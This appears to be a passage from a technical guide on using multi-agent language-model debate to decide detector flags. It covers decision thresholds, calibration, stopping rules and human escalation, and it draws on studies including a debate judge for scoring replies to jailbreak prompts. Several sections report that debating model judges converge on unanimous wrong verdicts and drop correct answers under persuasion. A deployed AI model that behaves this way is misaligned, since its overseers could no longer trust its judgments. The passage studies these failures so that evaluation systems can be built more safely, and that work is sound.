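When one kind of error is worse than the other, the flags most worth debating also change. A debate can reduce the expected loss by at most the expected loss of the best decision available without it, which is the smaller of (1 − p) × C_FP and p × C_FN. With automatic deletion, this is 0.5 for a flag with a 50% chance of being real, 0.9 at 90% and 0.09 at 99%. The best candidates for debate are therefore flags near the decision threshold rather than those on which the detector is evenly split. With fact-checkers, these are flags with about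 a 10% chance of being real, which a rule based on low confidence would skip.

### Setting the threshold and resetting it

To set a threshold, a designer needs flags from the detector that people have labelled as real or false. The debate runs on all of them, and the designer groups the results by the probability that the judge gave. Here is an invented example with 200 flags:

| Judge's stated probability | Flags | Real | Share real |
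|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| 0.95 | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| 0.70 | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| 0.30 | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 40 | 3 | 7.5% |

With fact-checkers, no other cut-off does better on these flags than the calculated threshold of 0.1. The system upholds the top four groups, which contain 53 false flags, and dismisses three correct flags. Each dismissed correct flag counts as much as nine false flags upheld, so the weighted total is 53 + 3 × 9 = 80.

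With automatic deletion, the calculated threshold of 0.9 does worse than dismissing every flag. The system upholds the top two groups, including 20 false flags, and misses 20 real ones, for a total penalty of 20 × 9 + 20 = 200, compared with 110 for dismissing everything. Raising the threshold to between 0.95 and 0.99 reduces the penalty to 80, because the system then upholds only two false flags, although it misses 62 real ones. The judge is therefore badly overconfident for automatic deletion, even though its stated confidence is usable with the other set of penalties.

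The designer can either choose the cut-off with the lowest cost, as here, or fit a curve that converts the judge's stated confidences into observed frequencies and then apply the formula. Elahi and colleagues fitted such a curve before combining confidences, using one set of labelled cases to fit it and another to tune the rest of the system. Final testing needs a further set, since a cut-off will look better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones.

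Checking a high threshold takes many labelled cases. In the example, 48 of 50 flags in the top group were real, but the true share could plausibly be as low as 86%, which is too low for deletion. Even with no false flags, it takes 29 labelled cases to show with 95% confidence that more than 90% of a group's flags are real.

A threshold is specific to the model and prompt it was set for. Using the same prompt, which combined the warning and both arguments, Hsiao measured a calibration error of 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.1% for its successor, Sonnet 4.6. Adding the warning and arguments lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 points in the older group of models and raised it by an average of 0.7 points in the newer group. An update can also rule out a method altogether. Google stopped giving users access to Gemini's token probabilities with version 3.0 Pro, so a threshold based on them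 can't carry over.

The threshold also has to change when the share of real flags changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose half of the labelled flags were real, but only one in ten is real in use. The prior odds have fallen from 1:1 to 1:9. If the judge responds to real and false flags as before, the odds for every flag fall by a factor of nine. A score that used to mean a 90% chance that the flag was real (odds of 9:1) now means a 50% chance.

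To keep making decisions at the right point, the designer has to multiply the odds at the old threshold by the ratio of the old prior odds to the new ones, which is 9 here. For automatic deletion, the odds rise from 9 to 81, so the threshold on the old scale rises from 0.9 to 0.988. For fact-checkers, the odds rise from 1/9 to 1, so the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The correction fails if the flags themselves have changed, for example because people who spread false posts have learned to make them more convincing. The designer then needs newly labelled flags.

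## Mathematical answers and harmful replies: when the rounds run out

Raising a confidence threshold leaves more flags unresolved when a debate reaches its round limit. In such cases, one system for mathematical answers rejects any answer with too little support, while another for harmful replies gives every reply a score, however uncertain.

### Five checkers and a rule about support

*VeRA* generates new mathematics problems automatically, so it needs a reliable way to check answers. A side study used 58 hard competition problems, each with one correct answer and two or three wrong ones, making 195 candidates in total. If each candidate is treated as a flag that means "this answer is correct", a false positive is a wrong answer that the system accepts.

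Five copies of GPT-5.2 review each candidate under different instructions. One checks the algebra, one checks whether the theorems apply, one solves the problem independently, one looks at boundary cases, and one looks at the calculations. The copies can read one another's arguments and vote on the candidate, and none is assigned a side or acts as judge.

Each checker considers the strongest argument against its own view and then records one of three assessments: the evidence supports the answer, the evidence refutes it, or the reasoning is insufficient. In every round, it sees the current tally and the open disagreements, and must answer an opposing claim and run a new check. A unanimous vote can end the debate after two full rounds, and no debate runs longer than five. The system accepts an answer only if at least three checkers record it as supported.

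The third assessment makes this rule strict. If two checkers support an answer and the other three find no mistake but can't confirm it, the system rejects the answer. A system that accepts any answer nobody has refuted would accept it. The strict rule helps against fluent but wrong solutions, where the mistake may be too subtle for any checker to find.

| Mean of three runs | Single judge | Debate |
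|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, of 137 | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Right answers rejected, of 58 | 27.7 | 21.0 |
| Precision | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Recall | 52.3% | 63.8% |
| Problems with every candidate classified correctly, of 58 | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Model calls per candidate | 1 | up to 25 |

The debate reduced both kinds of error, which few of the debates in earlier sections did. Sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.0 to 2.4, so the debate was better at telling right answers from wrong ones and didn't just move the decision boundary. When the debate accepts an answer, the odds that it is right are multiplied by about 29, compared with 2.9 for the single judge. If only one candidate in ten were right, about 76% of the answers accepted by the debate would be right, compared with 24% for the judge.

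The debate still rejected 36% of the correct answers. *VeRA* gives three reasons: some solutions were too hard to check, some checkers raised false mathematical objections, and sometimes the evidence was mixed and fell short of three supporting votes. It doesn't report how many of the 21 rejected answers the checkers had refuted and how many only lacked support. The rule rejects both kinds, although answers that only lacked support are unresolved.

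Some of the improvement probably comes from the extra calls. If five copies of the single judge voted and their errors were independent, a majority would accept about 4% of the wrong answers and 54% of the right ones. The debate did better on both, accepting 2% and 64%, and a real vote would probably do worse than this estimate because copies share errors. But a fair comparison would give the vote 25 calls too, or let the single judge reason for longer, since both systems ran at low reasoning effort.

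Sun, Xu and colleagues appear to describe the same study in *When Wrong Answers Look Right*, and they add an ablation. After they allowed for repeated checking, most of the remaining drop in false positives came from the support rule and from giving the checkers different roles. This implies that repetition alone accounted for part of the overall drop.

Another check in *VeRA* shows that a stricter rule can reduce false acceptances but greatly increase false rejections. Before the pipeline accepts a new problem, a judge model has to tell the problem's answer apart from slightly altered ones in five trials. On 50 test items, requiring four correct verdicts out of five led to one false acceptance and three false rejections. Requiring all five led to no false acceptances but 14 false rejections.

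A support rule can also protect real findings. The verdict that needs positive evidence depends on which error is worse. A security team that fears missed flaws could dismiss a flag only when three checkers refute it, so a verdict of "insufficient" would leave the flag in place.

### A critic, a defender and a judge

In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) used debate to decide whether a model's reply was harmful. They were studying jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to help with something it would normally refuse. The critic, which argues that the reply is harmful, is the advocate, and the defender is the skeptic.

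The test set contains 11,100 replies from 11 model configurations. The requests came from 100 harmful goals, stated plainly or through one of 11 attack methods. A person and two model judges scored each reply from 1 (safe) to 10 (direct and detailed help). If the highest and lowest of these scores differed by more than two points, two more people reviewed the reply without seeing the models' scores. An error shared by the first person and both models would therefore not have triggered this review.

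The system first screens out obvious refusals. For each remaining reply, it selects the five most relevant safety questions and removes meaningless text that an attacker may have added. The critic and the defender then argue over those questions for up to three rounds, and the judge gives a score from 1 to 10, which the system converts into a yes-or-no label.

Lin and colleagues measured agreement with the human labels by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

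κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The debate reached a κ of 0.733 with the small open model Qwen3-14B. GPT-4o judging alone reached 0.759 but cost more than twice as much, and an earlier multi-agent judge that also used Qwen3-14B reached 0.555. The prices date from the summer of 2025, and newer models have since replaced both GPT-4o and Qwen3, so the debate may no longer be cheaper.

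Kappa also doesn't show how many harmless replies a judge wrongly flags, which is the number that matters most for a filter. Suppose 300 of 1,000 replies are harmful, which is close to the average over the attack methods. A judge that missed 100 of them and raised no false alarms would have a κ of 0.74, and so would a judge that caught all 300 but wrongly flagged 123 harmless replies. Lin and colleagues report neither precision nor a false-positive rate, so it is unclear which kind of error the debate reduced.

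They did vary the number of rounds.

| Rounds allowed | κ | Cost per 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | $0.12 |
| 1 | 0.696 | $0.29 |
| 2 | 0.714 | $0.36 |
| 3 | 0.733 | $0.41 |
| 4 | 0.726 | $0.44 |
| 5 | 0.722 | $0.47 |

The first round produced about three-quarters of the gain. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline after the third round to noise and accumulating errors, but the decline is small, and they give no margins of error. They also chose the three-round limit using the same replies as for the main result, which may make that result look slightly better than it is. They did not include a control in which the judge simply looked at each reply several times.

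A debate ends before the limit if it reaches an immediate verdict of safe or unsafe, if both sides name the same level of risk, or if a new speech is at least 85% similar to an earlier one. The costs suggest that most debates ended early. The first round added 16 cents per thousand replies and the fourth added only 2, even though the transcript is longer in later rounds. If so, the fourth and fifth rounds affected only a minority of cases, presumably the hardest.

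The system labels every reply harmful or not harmful, even those scored 5 or 6, the middle of the scale, which is meant for uncertain cases. The human labelling was more careful here, because a large disagreement brought in more reviewers. The debate could use a similar rule and send any reply scored 5 or 6 to a person.

### Why another round may not settle a case

Debaters eventually run out of new arguments. The similarity check in Lin and colleagues' system catches near-copies of earlier speeches but would miss a paraphrase. *M3MAD-Bench* found that accuracy levelled off or fluctuated over successive rounds, because debates corrected some wrong answers but also persuaded models to abandon right ones. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026), accuracy was close to its peak from the second round to the fifth, and later rounds mostly added cost.

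Agreement can also come too early. In the twelve-round debates that Batra and colleagues ran, 94% to 99% of the groups that disagreed at first were unanimous by the end, compared with about 36% when the models reconsidered alone. Groups that went from a two-to-one split to unanimity settled on the majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. The models revised little in later rounds, whether that answer was right or wrong.

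In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, every wrong decision by a panel of code judges was unanimous by the third round. A verification vote corrected some errors when held before the debate and none when held after. A system that uses disagreement to find doubtful cases should therefore record each model's verdict before any model reads another's.

When the sides are fixed, the risk is instead that one role gives in too easily, as VulTrial's skeptic did over three rounds.

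The third obstacle is insufficient evidence to decide the question. For example, a reply might tell a story in which a character describes half of a dangerous procedure. The critic can cite the steps it includes, and the defender can respond that the rest are missing. Whether the reply would help someone depends on what the reader already knows, which can't be determined from the transcript. In mathematics, the equivalent is a proof step that none of the checkers can verify.

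More argument shouldn't change the verdict in such cases. If the evidence leaves a flag with a 50% chance of being real, an ideal judge will still say 50% after hearing the same evidence described five more times, but a real judge may drift to 80% because one side argued more persuasively. Growing confidence without a new check is therefore a warning sign. *VeRA* partly guards against this by requiring a new check in every round, and a designer could go further by ending the debate as soon as neither side has a new check to offer.

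### Stopping when the verdicts settle

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, proposed ending a debate once its results stop changing. Seven copies of a model judge each item, read one another's responses and judge again, for up to ten rounds. After each round, the method counts how many of the seven are right on every item in the test set and fits a curve to the counts. It then compares the curve with the one from the round before:

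D_t = the largest value of |F_t(x) − F_(t−1)(x)| over all x

Here F_t(x) is the estimated probability, after round t, that a judge's rate of correct verdicts is at most x. If D_t is 0.20, the results are still shifting. The debates stop once D_t has stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. Requiring the second round guards against stopping on a temporary dip, as in one test where D_t fell below 0.05 and then rose again.

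Over 22 combinations of model and test set, the rule stopped the debates after two to eight rounds, with an average of five. Compared with running all ten rounds, it reduced accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on average and 1.03 at most.

The method requires knowing which verdicts are correct, and it picks one stopping point for a whole set of items, practical limitations that its name obscures. A designer can use it to choose a round limit from labelled examples, but not to determine whether the debate about a new flag is finished. A version for unlabelled flags could count the judges that vote to uphold, though Hu and colleagues didn't test one.

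Stable verdicts can also be wrong. On one test set, the seven judges were mostly either all right or all wrong by the second round, and *From Debate to Decision* points out that a stability rule treats these two outcomes alike. The result of ten rounds is also not always worth reproducing. On one set of reasoning questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.0% with debate, below the 81.8% it scored with a simple majority vote.

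Other rules work on one case at a time. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) compares several. One stops the debate when a majority agrees. Another stops it when entropy, a measure of how divided the votes are, falls below a set level. With two options and five voters, a 3–2 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits, a 4–1 split 0.72 and a unanimous vote 0. Under a third rule, a judge scores the arguments in each of the first two rounds, and the debate stops if the same answer scores highest both times. If their conditions aren't met, the second and third rules fall back on a majority, so an unsettled case still gets an answer.

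*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) borrows the sequential probability ratio test from quality control. After each round, a judge model scores how closely the debaters agree, from 0 to 1. The test adds up the evidence for and against convergence and stops when either side is strong enough. If the designer allows a 5% chance of each kind of error, the standard stopping limits are odds of 19 to 1 either way. These error rates apply to whether the debaters have converged, not whether their answer is correct. The standard test also assumes that observations are independent, but rounds of the same debate are not.

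In a debate with fixed roles, the judge's estimates are a natural guide to whether to run another round. Suppose a verdict takes effect when the judge gives a flag at least a 90% chance of being real or at most a 10% chance. If its estimates over three rounds are 55%, 57% and 56%, a fourth round is unlikely to help, and the system should record the flag as unresolved. If they are 55%, 68% and 80%, another round may be worth running, provided that new evidence caused the rise.

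A short fixed limit on rounds may work as well as any of this. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* compared a cutoff at the third round with the full debate and with two adaptive rules. The cutoff had the highest average accuracy and used the fewest tokens, although its lead over stopping one round earlier or later could be due to chance. Two or three rounds is a reasonable default until a designer has labelled cases of their own.

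### What to do with an unresolved flag

Suppose 100 flags are unresolved and 30 of them are real. The table compares four defaults, plus a version of the fourth in which the human reviewer is right 92% of the time. The third default uses the detector's earlier score, which we assume would uphold 60% of the real flags and 30% of the false ones. The last two columns give the total loss when the less serious error has a weight of 1 and the more serious one has a weight of 9, not counting the reviewer's time.

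| Default | Real findings lost | False flags upheld | Human readings | Loss if a miss is worse | Loss if a false flag is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the flag | 30 | 0 | 0 | 270 | 30 |
| Keep the flag | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 630 |
| Restore the earlier score | 12 | 21 | 0 | 129 | 201 |
| Send it to a person who is always right | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Send it to a person who is right 92% of the time | 2.4 | 5.6 | 100 | 27 | 53 |

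Dismissing unresolved cases makes sense for *VeRA*, because losing an answer only makes the collection smaller, while keeping a wrong one contaminates it. In a search for rare security flaws, it could be disastrous. If these 100 flags belonged to the earlier example of 585 flags with 90 real ones, dismissing them would discard a third of the real ones.

By the threshold formula, keeping the flag is the better of the two simple defaults here whenever a miss is more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times as bad as a false flag. The arbiter in the contract debate similarly keeps the original answer unless the evidence against it is strong.

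Restoring the earlier score when the judge is unsure, as the misinformation system does, makes sense only if the detector gave a graded score. If it gave a plain yes, every item in the queue has the same earlier verdict, so restoring it keeps every flag the judge was unsure about. Even a graded score may be least reliable on these flags, since debate couldn't settle them.

If false flags are the worse error, a human reviewer who is right 92% of the time does more harm than dismissing every flag (53 against 30 in the last column), even before counting the time spent. If misses are worse, human review is better than keeping every flag only when one reading counts as less than about 0.43 of a false flag. In many systems a person reads every upheld flag anyway, so keeping a flag already sends it to a person, and labeling it as unresolved would be enough.

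The 92% figure comes from *Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a debate built around this default. The task was to decide whether a passage supports an answer to a search query. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B start on opposite sides but may switch. If they agree within two rounds, their shared label stands. Otherwise, three crowd workers see both sides' final arguments and decide by majority vote.

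On 700 cases with expert labels, the debate sent 3.5% to people. On the rest, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on relevant and irrelevant passages) was 95.2%. A method that escalated cases when one model's confidence was low reached 82.1% when it sent the same share to people, and it had to send half of all cases to reach 96.3%. At least with this model, disagreement after a debate was a far better sign of a hard case than low confidence.

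People also judged the escalated cases more accurately when they could read the debate, with a balanced accuracy of 92.0% compared with 87.3% without it. When a language model ruled on those cases instead, balanced accuracy over the whole set was 93.3%, compared with 95.1% when people ruled. With the model ruling, balanced accuracy was 90.0% with a limit of one round and 93.2% with a limit of three, though the third round didn't improve it. More rounds didn't reliably reduce false agreement either.

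False agreement is the weak point of this design, because no person reviews a case when both debaters make the same mistake. Among the cases the debaters settled, they accepted about 8% of the irrelevant passages. Ban and colleagues then labeled 116,622 passages, and the system marked 29,824 as relevant. If the error rates from the test carried over, only about three-quarters of those are actually relevant, even though people reviewed all 4,056 cases of open disagreement.

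*From Debate to Decision* describes a system that tries to catch such cases by escalating some unanimous verdicts too. Three different models each output a probability for every answer to an exam question. The system averages these probabilities and keeps every answer whose average is above a cutoff, chosen using labelled questions so that the right answer is kept about 95% of the time. If one answer is left, the system acts on it, and if several are left, it sends the list to a person.

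After the last round, the models all agreed on a wrong answer to 586 questions and on the right answer to 3,434. The rule would have sent 82% of the wrong answers to a person, but also 32% of the right ones. Reviewers would have read 1,575 answers, of which about 480, or three in ten, were wrong. A simpler rule, which acts on the top answer only if its average probability is at least 95%, did almost as well. It would have escalated 79% of the wrong answers and 27% of the right ones.

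The workload for human reviewers depends heavily on the subject. When the system could act as soon as a single answer remained, it left them less than 2% of the mathematics questions but 94% of the law questions. For a yes-or-no flag, the list of remaining answers would not help, because an uncertain case would always leave both on it. The reviewer would need the arguments, as in Ban and colleagues' design, or new evidence.
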